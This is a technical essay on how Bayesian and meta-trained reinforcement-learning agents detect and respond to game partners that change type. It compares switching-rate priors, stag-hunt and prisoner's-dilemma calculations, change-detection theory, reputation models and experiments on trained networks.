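In the second game, the agent and its partner walk around a 10 × 10 grid for 100 steps, picking up coloured coins and taking them to banks. Collecting a coin earns 0.1, and taking it to the bank of its colour earns 1, but taking it to the wrong bank loses 1. Two of the three scripted partners collect a single colour, and the third alternates between colours. A partner waits if it can't find a coin of the colour it wants, so the agent does best to work out that colour and collect the others.

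Zintgraf and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times and found these average scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| MeLIBA | 10.1 (0.1) |
| MeLIBA with only the permanent trait | 10.0 (0.2) |
| Older method that samples from the belief | 10.2 (0.05) |
| Plain recurrent agent (RL²) | 7.7 (0.3) |
| Agent without memory | 1.3 (0.9) |

The plain recurrent agent closed about three quarters of the gap in score between the agent without memory and MeLIBA. At one point the paper describes it as failing to outperform the agent without memory, but this is inconsistent with the scores. Neither sampling from the belief nor leaving out the mental state hurt performance here.

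Zintgraf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the partner's type from each agent's internal state. The classifier did well with MeLIBA but only partly succeeded with the plain recurrent agent, though its accuracy there rose as the game went on. The recurrent agent therefore had some information about its partner but still scored 2.4 points less than MeLIBA. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that it had not learned to use that information.

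An agent can hold information without using it, as the untrained networks in Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks seem to have done. But this experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from unused information and how much from information the agent never had. Zintgraf and colleagues had expected a plain recurrent agent to struggle in such games because its reward depends on the partner's actions, which can depend on the history of play in complicated ways.

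Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks*. They used a guessing game in which the partner picks among five actions, with probabilities that stay fixed for ten rounds. The agent's boldest guess earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, and its most cautious guess earns 0.2 or nothing. One agent had a separate network trained to predict the partner's probabilities. This agent and RL² both did well when the partner strongly favoured one action, but RL² fell behind as the partner became harder to predict, and its results varied more between runs.

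That agent received only a best estimate of the partner's probabilities, with no measure of uncertainty. The estimate is enough in this game because the partner ignores the agent, the agent sees every move no matter what it does, and the expected reward depends only on the average probability of each partner action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent would also need to know how much it could still learn about the partner.

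According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a single agent trained on a whole population of partners tends to become a "static generalist" that treats them all much alike. This is consistent with the Bayesian account if the agent has no memory or would gain little by adapting. Otherwise, as in Treasure Hunt, the agent's failure to adapt means that training stopped short of the optimum.

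### Partners that react and partners that change by themselves

The partners in MeLIBA's pool can adapt during a game, but Zintgraf and colleagues clear their memory before the next one. An agent trained with them therefore has no incentive to maintain a good reputation, because a partner it exploits in one game will have no memory of it in the next. Zintgraf and colleagues leave partners that learn across games to future work, since an agent facing them would also need a prior over their learning methods.

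Within a single game, a partner may start to cooperate in response to the agent or independently of it. A tit-for-tat partner responds to the agent's moves, so the agent can bring about the change by offering to cooperate. But if a partner defects for twenty rounds and then adopts tit-for-tat regardless of what the agent has done, the agent can only watch for the change and respond to it.

Reactive partners can also change for the worse. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner that cooperates after the agent cooperates, but may respond to a defection by defecting for ever. The chance of this is 10 per cent in one version and 50 per cent in another. An agent can only find out which version it faces by defecting, which may end cooperation permanently.

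The agent's own earlier moves determine which explanation of the partner's behavior the evidence supports. Suppose both players defect for twenty rounds and the partner then cooperates in round 21. A tit-for-tat player would have copied the agent's last defection, so unless the move was a slip, the partner has changed on its own. If the agent had cooperated in round 20, tit-for-tat would prescribe the same move.

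Formally, the same theory covers partners that change by themselves. The designer can replace "always defect, which may turn into tit-for-tat" with a family of fixed types, including one that changes after round 1, one that changes after round 2, and so on, plus one that never changes. If the partner changes with probability h per round, the type that changes after round k has the share h(1 − h)^(k−1) of the family's prior probability. This switching rate h is therefore part of the prior, just as the share of defectors is. If h is 1 per cent, 63 per cent of these partners change at some point in a hundred-round game. If it is 0.1 per cent, only 9 per cent do.

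An agent can fail completely if its list of partner types leaves out such changes. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner that randomly switches between always choosing A and always choosing B. Once the partner has played both actions, each fixed type is ruled out, so both have probability zero and Bayes' rule can no longer be applied.

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) dealt with this by replacing the product in Bayes' rule with a sum that gives recent moves more weight. The method was tested in a food-gathering game with a partner that switched among four rules every 10 to 20 steps. The agent did as well as one that always knew the current rule, and better than one using the standard posterior.

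In another experiment, 186 visitors to a science exhibition played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer. The agent with the adjusted beliefs earned as much for itself as a rival learning algorithm did, and the combined score of agent and human was significantly higher than with the rival.

Forgetting is a disadvantage when partners don't change. Suppose an agent considers two types of partner, one that always defects and one that defects half the time, and its partner defects every round. Using Bayes' rule, the agent soon becomes almost certain that its partner is the first type. Albrecht and colleagues show that if the agent instead adds up the probabilities each type assigned to the partner's actions, weighting every round equally, its belief in the first type never rises above two thirds. How much an agent should forget depends on how often partners change, and Albrecht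 and Ramamoorthy set the amount by hand.

Meta-training would set h from the pool, but most of the pools described here contain no partners that change by themselves. The fixed partners of Weis and colleagues, the partners in the guessing game and the evader in the chase all keep one type for the whole episode, so h is zero. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) also makes h zero, by giving its player a hand-written prior in which every combination of four reaction probabilities is equally likely and none of the four ever changes.

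## How the prior decides whether cooperation returns

If partners in the training pool never change type, an agent that is optimal for that pool must attribute a partner's early bad behaviour and later good behaviour to a single type. If some partners do change, the agent can conclude that its partner has switched to a better type. The switching rate, h, affects how much good behaviour the agent needs to see before it concludes this and, when it must give up reward to see that behaviour, whether it does so.

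### A belief that allows for change

Let b be the agent's belief that its partner is now a good one. For simplicity, suppose that a bad partner turns good with probability h in each round and that a good partner stays good. The agent then updates b in two steps. Before the partner moves, the agent allows for the chance that it has just changed:

b′ = b + (1 − b)h

It then applies Bayes' rule to the partner's move, x:

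new b = b′ × π(x | good) / [b′ × π(x | good) + (1 − b′) × π(x | bad)]

If h is zero, b′ equals b and only the ordinary rule is left.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives the same two steps for the general problem of detecting, as soon as possible, that noisy data have started to come from a different source, as when a machine begins to fail or an epidemic starts. In the simplest version, the change has the same probability in every period, as in the family of fixed types described earlier. The agent then needs to track only the number b, rather than the whole family, to predict the partner's next move.

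The mathematician Albert Shiryaev proved that, in this simplest version, the best rule is to declare a change as soon as b reaches a threshold. No other rule has a shorter average delay for the same risk of a false alarm. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the rule is also close to optimal for many other priors and kinds of data if false alarms must be very rare. In a game, the payoffs set the threshold.

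### Watching a partner reform

In the stag hunt from before, hunting hare always earns 3, while hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if it doesn't. A reliable partner hunts stag with probability 0.95 and an unreliable one with probability 0.05, whatever the agent does. The agent sees the partner's choice whichever animal it hunts, so both actions give it the same information. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore picks the action with the higher expected reward in each round.

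With a reliable partner, hunting stag earns 3.8 on average, 0.8 more than hunting hare. With an unreliable one, it earns 0.2, 2.8 less than hunting hare. The agent should hunt stag when the odds that the partner is reliable are better than 2.8 to 0.8, or 3.5 to 1, which means a probability above 0.778 that the partner is reliable.

If the partner keeps hunting hare, the agent's belief b stops falling when it is close to h/18. Each hare divides the odds by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), but the chance of a reform adds about h to b each round, and at that level the two effects balance. For the values of h used here, an agent that starts from even odds gets there within about seven rounds, so it has the same belief about a partner that has hunted hare for twenty rounds as about one that has done so for two hundred.

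Then the partner starts to hunt stag. With h = 0.01, b is 0.00056 at the end of the bad run. The chance of a reform raises it to 0.0106. Seeing a stag then raises it to 0.0106 × 0.95 / (0.0106 × 0.95 + 0.9894 × 0.05), or about 0.17. A second stag takes it to 0.80, which is above the threshold. The table gives the belief after each good round for three switching rates:

| Good rounds so far | h = 0.01 | h = 0.0001 | h = 0.000001 |
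|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00056 | 0.0000056 | 0.000000056 |
| 1 | 0.169 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.803 | 0.038 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.433 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.126 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.733 |
| 6 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.981 |

The agent goes back to hunting stag after 2, 4 and 6 good rounds respectively. While it waits, it earns 3 points a round instead of 4, so it loses 2, 4 or 6 points in total. Making reform a hundred times rarer adds only about a round and a half to the wait on average, because seeing the partner hunt stag once multiplies the odds of reform by 19, and seeing it twice multiplies them by 361.

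With h = 0, if the agent starts with even odds and sees 20 bad rounds, the odds against the partner are 19^20 to 1. Each good round cancels one bad round, so 20 good rounds only bring the belief back to 0.5, and the agent hunts stag again after 21. After 200 bad rounds, it would need 201 good ones.

With a switching rate of one in a million, an exact Bayesian watching this partner therefore behaves much more as it would with a rate of one in a hundred than with a rate of zero. Whether reform is possible at all affects its behaviour more than how common reform is.

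A network also needs practice with partners that reform, and the rate h strongly affects how much it gets. Suppose half the partners in the pool start out unreliable. With h = 0.01, about one episode in 700 contains a partner that hunts hare for 20 rounds and reforms in round 21. With h at one in a million, about one episode in 5.6 million does. An agent trained for 5 million episodes, as the bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues were, would probably meet such a partner at most once.

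The recovery is also this fast only because the two types are so easy to tell apart. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, the change shifts the average of a noisy signal by one standard deviation and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in each period. Waiting until the belief that the change has happened reaches 0.8, which is close to the stag hunt's threshold, gave an average delay of about 7 observations and a false alarm rate of 12 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut false alarms to 0.6 per cent but doubled the delay to about 14 observations. In a game where misplaced trust does more damage, the agent would similarly have to accept a longer delay.

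The prior so far assumes that a reliable partner never relapses, so an agent with this prior is slow to notice the "lapsed saint" of Harford and Solomon's title. Suppose that h is 0.01 and that a reformed partner hunts stag for 20 rounds, then goes back to hare for good. The agent attributes the hares to chance and keeps hunting stag through 19 of them, losing 3 points a round. If the prior also gave reliable partners a 1 per cent chance of relapsing in each round, the agent would stop after 2 hares, and it would still forgive a reformed partner after 2 good rounds. Designers who add only improving partners to a training pool would therefore make the agent quick to forgive but slow to notice a relapse.

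### Histories with probability zero

Now suppose that neither type ever slips, so a reliable partner always hunts stag and an unreliable one never does, and that h is zero. Twenty hares followed by a stag then has probability zero, and Bayes' rule fails, as it did for Albrecht and colleagues' partner that switched between A and B. *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2019), which models computer network defenders with beliefs about the other side's type, states the general result that if the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, the history is unreachable and the update does not apply.

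Training leaves the same gap, because a history that never occurs has no effect on the agent's score. An agent that forgives the partner at once and an agent that never forgives it can both be Bayes-optimal for this pool. If a trained network refuses to cooperate with such a partner, we can't conclude that the refusal follows from the prior.

Whether a probability is zero or merely small can change how soon the agent should trust its partner again. If reliable partners sometimes hunt hare but unreliable ones never hunt stag, a single stag after twenty hares proves that the partner is reliable, and the agent should trust it immediately. The agent should also trust it immediately if neither type slips but h is above zero, because only a partner that had become reliable could have hunted that stag. If both types slip one time in twenty and h is zero, the agent should wait for 21 rounds of stag.

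Bayes' rule does give an answer in this last case, but a network still can't learn it directly from training. Either type has about a 3 in 10^27 chance of producing 20 hares and then 20 stags. No training run will contain that history, so a network could only learn the right response by generalising.

A positive switching rate doesn't help either if the partner switches to a strategy outside the prior's support. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes planning methods for an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma that switches at random among tit-for-tat, always defecting and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. These methods account for switching, but if the opponent also uses a strategy that isn't on the list, the policy they produce will be suboptimal after most of the opponent's switches.

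### Testing a partner that may have reformed

In the stag hunt, the agent only had to watch. In the prisoner's dilemma, it may have to pay for the information.

Suppose a partner that always defects may have switched to tit-for-tat, that neither type makes mistakes, and that this time there is no unprompted cooperative move to reveal the switch. The agent has been defecting, so both types would defect and it can't tell them apart. Its belief b that the partner has switched still rises by (1 − b)h each round, because the partner has had one more chance to switch.

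The agent can find out by cooperating once and then defecting while it watches for the reply. If the reply is cooperation, the agent cooperates from then on. With the payoffs used earlier, it earns:

| Round | Agent's move | Points against always defect | Points against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Reply | Defect | 0 | 2 |
| Next round | Cooperate only if the reply was cooperation | 0 | −1 |
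| Each later round | The same | 0 | 1 |

The −1 in the third row arises because tit-for-tat copies the agent's defection from the reply round. If n rounds follow the test, the agent earns 2 − 1 + (n − 2) = n − 1 points in them against tit-for-tat and nothing against an always-defector. The test is therefore worth

−1 + b(n − 1)

compared with defecting to the end. (This leaves out the extra point that the agent could take by defecting in the last round.) With 21 rounds to follow, the test pays when b is above 5 per cent.

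Cooperating twice in a row, as in the earlier 50-round example, teaches the agent the same thing but loses 2 points to an always-defector instead of 1. It earns one point more against tit-for-tat, so it is the better plan only when b is above one half. In that example, the test that loses only 1 point lowers the belief needed from 4 per cent to about 2. That test includes a defection, which tit-for-tat forgives after one round, but cooperating twice would be safer if the pool contained reformed partners that never forgive a defection.

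If the partner fails the test, b drops to zero. After m more rounds it has grown to 1 − (1 − h)^m, the probability that the partner has changed in the meantime. The next table shows how many rounds must pass after a failed test before another one is worth more than never testing again:

| Rounds to follow the test | Belief needed | Wait if h = 0.01 | Wait if h = 0.001 | Wait if h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
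| 81 | 1.25% | 2 | 13 | never |
| 21 | 5% | 6 | 52 | never |
| 6 | 20% | 23 | 224 | never |

The switching rate h matters much more here than in the stag hunt, where a reformed partner kept producing evidence that soon outweighed even a very low h. Here, the agent sees no evidence until it gives up some reward to get it, and whether it does so depends only on its prior. When h is ten times lower, the agent has to wait about ten times longer, which may be longer than the game. With h = 0, an agent acting optimally under its prior would never find out that its partner was ready to cooperate, even if 80 rounds remained.

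Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, consider the same change, from always defecting to tit-for-tat. Their agent first learns, correctly, to defect. After that it sees only mutual defection, so it misses the change, an effect they call "shadowing". Many learning methods make this problem worse by exploring less over time.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues address this with R-max#, an algorithm that keeps re-testing actions. It records when it last updated its model of each action in each situation. If this was more than τ rounds ago, it discards that model and sets the action's expected reward to the highest in the game, so the agent tries the action again. They prove that the algorithm will learn a near-optimal response after a switch, provided, among other things, that the opponent keeps each strategy for long enough. They advise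 setting τ high enough for the agent to learn a good model, low enough for it to detect changes, and in line with the opponent's switching times if these are known.

A growing belief has a similar effect to R-max#'s optimism about anything it hasn't checked recently. In R-max#, the designer sets the interval between checks directly by choosing τ, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent's interval follows from h, the payoffs and the time left. A designer who fixes the training pool therefore also fixes the interval, knowingly or not.

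The table compares a single test now with no test, and leaves out the option of testing later. With h = 0.01, 21 rounds to follow and 6 rounds since the last failure, a test now is worth 0.17 points. If the agent waits one more round, b is higher and the test is worth 0.29, even though one fewer round remains. An agent that could test only once should therefore wait longer than the table suggests.

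An agent that can test repeatedly loses a point in each failed test, but if it tests less often, it spends longer defecting against a partner that has already reformed. In a very long game, an agent that tests every m rounds loses about 1/(hm) points in failed tests before the partner reforms and about m/2 points from the delay afterwards. The total loss is lowest when m is the square root of 2/h, which is about 14 rounds for h = 0.01 and 45 for h = 0.001. If h = 0, the agent still has no reason to test.

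A similar pattern appears in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008), which considers a user choosing among communication channels that switch between good and bad even when unobserved. If a good channel is likely to stay good, the user stays with it for as long as it works. When a channel turns out to be bad, the user ranks it last. An agent that could choose among several partners would have the same reason to leave one that had just defected and to return to it later.

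The same calculations apply to a partner that defects for the first twenty rounds of a hundred-round game and cooperates in round 21. Suppose the partner began as an always-defector and might reform in any round. When it reforms, it cooperates once and then plays tit-for-tat. The agent has defected throughout. If there are no slips and h is above zero, the move in round 21 proves that the partner has reformed, and the agent should cooperate.

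If the partner does the opposite of what its rule prescribes one time in ten, its move in round 21 could be a slip. After that move, the agent's belief that the partner has reformed is about 10 per cent if h = 0.01 and about 0.1 per cent if h = 0.0001. Slips make cooperation less valuable and tests less reliable, but so many rounds remain that a belief of about 3 per cent is enough to justify an attempt. After the same twenty-one moves, the agent should therefore cooperate in round 22 if h = 0.01 and defect if h = 0.0001.

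### Trust in governments and other players that change

Economists have studied how trust recovers when a player's type can change unseen. In *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006), the player is a government, and households must decide whether to trust it. In each period, every household decides whether to produce a good. The government then either taxes the output at a fixed rate or confiscates all of it. A low-tax government always taxes at the fixed rate, while an opportunistic one can choose. At the start of each period, each type of government has a small chance of being replaced by the other, which the households don't see.

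Confiscation proves that the government is opportunistic, so the households' belief that they face a low-tax government falls to the probability of a replacement, which corresponds to h. This belief recovers more slowly than in the stag hunt because opportunistic governments often behave well too.

Phelan shows why opportunistic governments must confiscate only some of the time. If they always confiscated, one period without confiscation would prove that the government was low-tax, so an opportunist could gain an excellent reputation by holding back once, when few households were producing and there was little to take. If they never confiscated, all households would produce, and a government could confiscate without harming its reputation. In equilibrium, an opportunistic government confiscates at random, just often enough that households are indifferent between producing and not.

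A period without confiscation is therefore only weak evidence. Suppose households are willing to produce if the chance of confiscation is below one half, and low-tax governments have a 1 per cent chance of turning opportunistic in each period. Each period without confiscation then roughly doubles the belief that the government is low-tax, whereas a choice of stag multiplied the odds by 19. In Phelan's formula, trust returns in full after 5 such periods if the chance that a low-tax government replaces an opportunistic one is 1 in 100, after 12 if it is 1 in 10,000 and after 19 if it is 1 in a million. As this chance goes to zero, the number of periods grows without limit.

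More households produce with each period that passes without confiscation. Once they all do, an opportunistic government confiscates with certainty. If types were permanent, a sufficiently patient opportunist would never confiscate, because a single confiscation would end all trust permanently. If types can change, households can come to trust the government again after a confiscation, which removes this deterrent. Phelan finds that this happens however small the chance of a change is.

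The result holds when both sides act only on the households' current belief. Phelan describes another equilibrium that exists if they can also use the rest of the history and the government is patient enough. After a betrayal, households produce nothing for a fixed number of periods, whatever the government does in that time. Then they all produce, and the government doesn't confiscate. Households don't need to work out whether the government has changed, because the threat of another punishment gives even an opportunistic government a reason not to confiscate.

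The households also have an easier task than the agent in the prisoner's dilemma. Phelan assumes that even when almost nobody is producing, they see whether the government would confiscate, so they keep getting evidence while they distrust it. No household can influence the government, so none has a reason to take a loss to test it. If the government had nothing to tax and the households couldn't see its policy, they could stay distrustful indefinitely.

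Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, consider the problem from the perspective of the player whose reputation is at stake. This long-run player faces a series of short-run players and may be replaced in any period without their observing it. Ekmekci and colleagues calculate a lower bound on what the long-run player earns in any equilibrium, both at the start and after any history with positive probability.

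As the player becomes more patient and replacements become rarer, both bounds approach the Stackelberg payoff, which is what the player could earn by publicly committing to a strategy. This requires a sufficiently rich set of types, and the two limits must be approached at suitable rates, as they are, for example, when the game is played very frequently.

Because the bound applies after any possible history, a bad record is never final. Replacements are unseen, so however badly the player has behaved, the others must give some probability to its having just been replaced by a better one. Their belief therefore has a floor, as the agent's did in the stag hunt. Reputation keeps mattering only if this uncertainty is renewed. Phelan cites earlier work by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, who found that the effects of reputation disappear in the long run when types are permanent and actions are imperfectly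 observed.

### Feigned reform

In the prisoner's dilemma, a belief that recovers quickly also helps a partner that only pretends to have reformed, because betraying a cooperator earns it 2. In the stag hunt, a partner gains nothing by pretending, since hunting hare earns it 3 whether or not the agent trusts it.

Suppose a partner knows how the agent tests for tit-for-tat. The agent cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. The partner cooperates in the second round and defects in the third, as tit-for-tat would, but keeps defecting in the fourth, when tit-for-tat would have started to cooperate. Over these four rounds the partner earns 2, −1, 2 and 2, a total of 5 points, and the agent loses 1. A partner that had really become tit-for-tat would have earned 4.

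Whether cooperation returns after the betrayal depends on the agent's prior. If the prior rules out both relapses by reformed partners and accidental defections, the betrayal has probability zero and Bayes' rule doesn't define the agent's new belief. If the prior allows rare relapses but includes no partners that only pretend to reform, the agent concludes that its partner reformed and then relapsed, and its belief that the partner is reformed starts to grow again from zero.

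If the agent tests whenever its belief passes 5 per cent, then with h = 0.01 the partner can repeat the trick every 9 rounds and average 0.56 points a round. This is nearly twice the 0.29 that an always-defector gets from the same agent, but well below the 1 point a round from honest cooperation. With h = 0.001, the average falls to about 0.09. But with h above 0.05, the agent tests again immediately after each betrayal, so the partner earns 5 points every 4 rounds, or 1.25 a round, which is more than it would earn by actually reforming.

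The partner has to give up a point first by cooperating while the agent defects, so fewer partners will do it. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) makes the same observation about players who rebuild a reputation to exploit it again. Rebuilding it requires an action that earns less in the short run whatever the other side does, so only a sufficiently patient player has a reason to take it. A long game with frequent second chances suits such a player.

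Lowering h would protect the agent, but would also slow its cooperation with partners that have truly reformed. Including pretenders in the prior is a more precise solution. If half of the partners that pass the test are pretending, the test is worth −1 + b(n − 1)/2, where b is now the belief that the partner will pass. With 21 rounds to follow, the belief needed to justify a test doubles to 10 per cent. The agent still tests, but with h = 0.01 it waits 11 rounds after a failed test instead of 6. After a cooperative reply, with 20 rounds left, it is worth continuing to cooperate unless the chance that the partner is pretending is above 90 per cent.

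Such a prior also lets the agent learn from being betrayed. Suppose only 2 per cent of the partners that pass are pretending, and a truly reformed partner has a 1 per cent chance of relapsing in each round. A reformed partner has two chances to relapse before the round in which a pretender betrays the agent, or about 2 per cent in total, so a betrayal in that round is about equally likely to come from either. The agent's belief that the partner is a pretender therefore rises from 2 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the same thing happens again, the agent can be nearly certain that the partner is pretending, and it can stop offering this partner new chances while remaining willing to forgive others. A meta-trained agent can learn this response from its pool only if the pool contains both partners that pretend to reform and partners that really do.

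## How closely trained networks follow the Bayesian ideal

The calculations so far describe an exact Bayesian, which a trained network can at best approximate. Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks came close, but the coins and slot machines in their tasks kept the same odds for a whole episode. Cooperation with a reformed partner depends on how a network behaves after a change. The evidence on this is good for networks that only predict, but much thinner for agents that have to act.

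### Predicting a source that changes

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks to predict sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Each sequence is made up of segments, each generated by flipping a coin with its own bias, and the boundaries between segments are unmarked.

To see why this is hard, let a 1 stand for cooperation. A standard rule for a coin of unknown bias predicts a 1 with probability (ones so far + ½) / (items so far + 1). After 20 zeros and then 5 ones, the rule gives 21 per cent. A predictor given the information that the coin changed after the twentieth item would restart its count there and give 92 per cent. Without that information, a Bayesian predictor has to consider every place where a change might have happened and how likely each one was beforehand.

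This is usually too much to compute, but efficient exact algorithms exist for some priors. Genewein and colleagues used two of them as yardsticks and trained networks on four distributions of change points:

| Distribution | Where the changes fall |
|---|---|
| Regular | After every segment of a fixed length |
| Uniform | After segments of random length, with every length up to that of the whole sequence equally likely |
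| PTW (partition tree weighting) | At the midpoint with probability one half; if so, at the midpoint of each half with probability one half, and so on |
| LIN | Anywhere, under a prior that covers every way of dividing the sequence |

Under the PTW prior, a sequence of 256 items has four changes on average, though half of all sequences have none. A change at the midpoint is 128 times as likely as a change after any given odd-numbered item. A network has to learn this unusual pattern from examples alone.

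The networks were a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, versions of both with an added memory stack, and a transformer. Genewein and colleagues trained each from ten different starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences. They measured regret, the extra log loss compared with a predictor that always knows the current coin's bias.

On sequences like those in training, the networks came very close to the exact algorithms. With the LIN prior, every run of every network matched the optimum almost exactly. With the PTW prior, the best run of each network type was near the optimum, though the simple recurrent network did slightly worse. Some types were also less reliable from run to run. When segments had a fixed length, the networks learned when the changes would come and did as well as a predictor that was given the change points. An agent trained with bad partners that all reform in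 round 21 might therefore learn the round and pay little attention to the partner's behaviour.

The networks also continued to predict as if changes followed their training pattern when the pattern was different. On sequences with uniform segment lengths, the networks trained on LIN did about as well as the exact LIN algorithm, which is no longer optimal there. Those trained on PTW did slightly better than exact PTW, and the networks that had matched PTW most closely in training seemed to improve on it the least. The Bayesian account predicts this, since a network that approximates a prior more closely also reproduces more of the errors that prior causes.

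All the networks fell further behind the exact algorithm as sequences grew longer, up to 4,096 items. The LSTMs, with and without a stack, held up best. Some of the decline comes from the PTW prior, under which the most likely locations of changes shift as the sequence gets longer.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, found a similar match for a richer kind of data. Their transformers received 30 pairs of inputs and outputs, related by one linear rule up to some point and by another afterwards. The change came after 10 to 20 pairs in training and always after 12 in testing. A transformer given no information about the timing closely tracked an exact Bayesian average over the possible change points. It had learned the range of change points from training, so providing that range made no difference.

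The transformer was also somewhat less accurate before the change, because its predictions already allowed for one. When the change came, its error rose to almost ten times the normal level, and it needed several more observations to recover. An exact Bayesian has the same two difficulties. Dudley and colleagues also prove that some transformer can do this calculation, but they leave open whether training must produce one. The proof and these experiments on artificial data cover only a single change, and the test changes fell within the training range.

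### From prediction to play

These networks all predicted sequences that they could not influence, so they saw what happened after the change whatever they had predicted. An agent playing with a partner affects what it sees through its own actions, so if it keeps defecting against tit-for-tat, it sees only more defection.

The two kinds of training also differ in how strongly they correct a mistake that matters only after a rare change. Changes were common in Genewein and colleagues' PTW data, so the networks had plenty of practice with them. In the stag hunt from the last section, half the partners start out unreliable. If one of them hunts hare for 20 rounds and reforms in round 21 of 100, an agent that never trusts it again loses about 60 points. With h at 0.01, this happens in about one episode in 700, so the failure to forgive in this history alone lowers the average score by 0.09 points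 per episode. With h at one in a million, the loss is 0.00001 points per episode.

An exact Bayesian forgives in both cases. In the second case, learning to forgive adds almost nothing to a network's reward, and average scores would not reveal a failure to learn it. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a network forgives, unless partners reformed often in the test.

For agents that act, *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer playing slot machines with changing odds can achieve the slowest possible growth in its shortfall compared with always choosing the best lever of the moment. If the total amount of change is bounded, this shortfall grows like T^(2/3) over T pulls. But that transformer learns by supervised training, and the guarantee concerns how the shortfall grows in the worst case. Two agents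 with the same growth rate could still differ a lot in how many good rounds they need before they trust a partner again.

### Which prior a network learns

Even for prediction, a network does not always adopt the frequencies of its training pool as its prior. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems with eight hidden coefficients in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They created a fixed pool of training problems by drawing the coefficients from a normal distribution. The network saw up to 16 noisy examples of a problem and predicted each output in turn.

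They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors. The first has the list as its prior, and by the argument about averages it has the lowest possible training loss. The second has the whole normal distribution as its prior, so it can also solve problems that are not on the list.

With up to about 64 problems in the pool, the networks behaved like the first predictor, doing as well as possible on those problems and badly on new ones. With larger pools, they moved towards the second predictor and did much better on new problems, although this left their training loss above the minimum.

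Too little training does not fully explain this result. More training on the same list of problems brought the networks closer to the first predictor when the list was below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 problems, and closer to the second when it was above. A smaller model had a lower threshold, and training that model four times as long did not change the threshold. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training pool can't fully explain what these networks learn.

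The networks were still close to a Bayesian predictor, but one with a broader prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) build on this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers to predict draws from urns, solve linear problems and classify items. In all three settings, the networks moved between a predictor that assumes each task comes from the training list and one that assumes it comes from the wider distribution. With lists of medium length, the networks started closer to the predictor that assumes the wider distribution and switched to the one that assumes the list after more training.

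Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising the list gives a lower loss but is more complex, and training favours simple solutions until the difference in loss has had time to add up. A formula based on this idea predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, using three fitted parameters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four Bayesian predictors and describes a related crossover between identifying the task, which works better with few tasks and short sequences, and estimating the statistics directly, which works better with many tasks and long sequences.

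So the sceptics are right that the frequencies in a training pool don't always give the network's prior. But this matters less for reformed partners than it might seem. Suppose a pool contains two fixed types, which cooperate 10 and 90 per cent of the time and are equally common. A new partner defects 20 times and then cooperates 10 times. The table shows the probability that three Bayesian predictors give to cooperation in the next round:

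| Prior | Chance of cooperation |
|---|---|
| The two types, never changing | 10% |
| Every fixed rate of cooperation equally likely | 34% |
| The two types, with a 1 per cent chance per round that the worse one turns into the better | 90% |

A network that generalised from the narrower prior to the broader one would still be far from recognising the partner's reform. In the experiments above, the broader prior was the distribution from which the researchers drew the tasks, and nothing suggests that a network would add changes of type that its training never contained. Weis and colleagues generate each fixed partner from five freshly drawn numbers, so their agents have no list of partners to memorise, but the agents' prior should still not include partners that reform.

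Variety could matter more if the pool does contain reforms. A network might memorise the dates if bad partners reformed only in rounds 20, 40 and 60, but learn something closer to a constant switching rate if they reformed in many different rounds. Dudley and colleagues' transformers learned the range of dates in their training, which suggests that designers should vary the dates widely.

### Exploration that loses reward at first

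An agent that must test a partner faces a harder problem. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune gave agents 100 pulls on a slot machine with several levers. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The others give different rewards that average 0 across machines, but the best of them usually gives more than 0.5. A good agent tries the uncertain levers first, accepting a lower reward for a while, and then keeps pulling the best one.

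Norman and Clune trained RL², the plain recurrent approach, five times. Four of the five agents learned to pull only the safe lever and scored exactly 50. The average across all five was 56.1. Thompson sampling, which is posterior sampling applied to slot machines, scored 123.3, and Norman and Clune's own method scored 127.7. When they changed the safe lever to give a reward of 0, so that the agent lost nothing by exploring, RL² did well. The network could evidently remember and use what it had found, but the loss of reward during exploration had kept it from learning to explore.

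The same thing happened in two harder environments. In one, a maze where each reward location was more likely to be a trap than a treasure, all five RL² agents and all five VariBAD agents learned never to move. VariBAD has a separate belief network, so explicit beliefs did not solve the problem.

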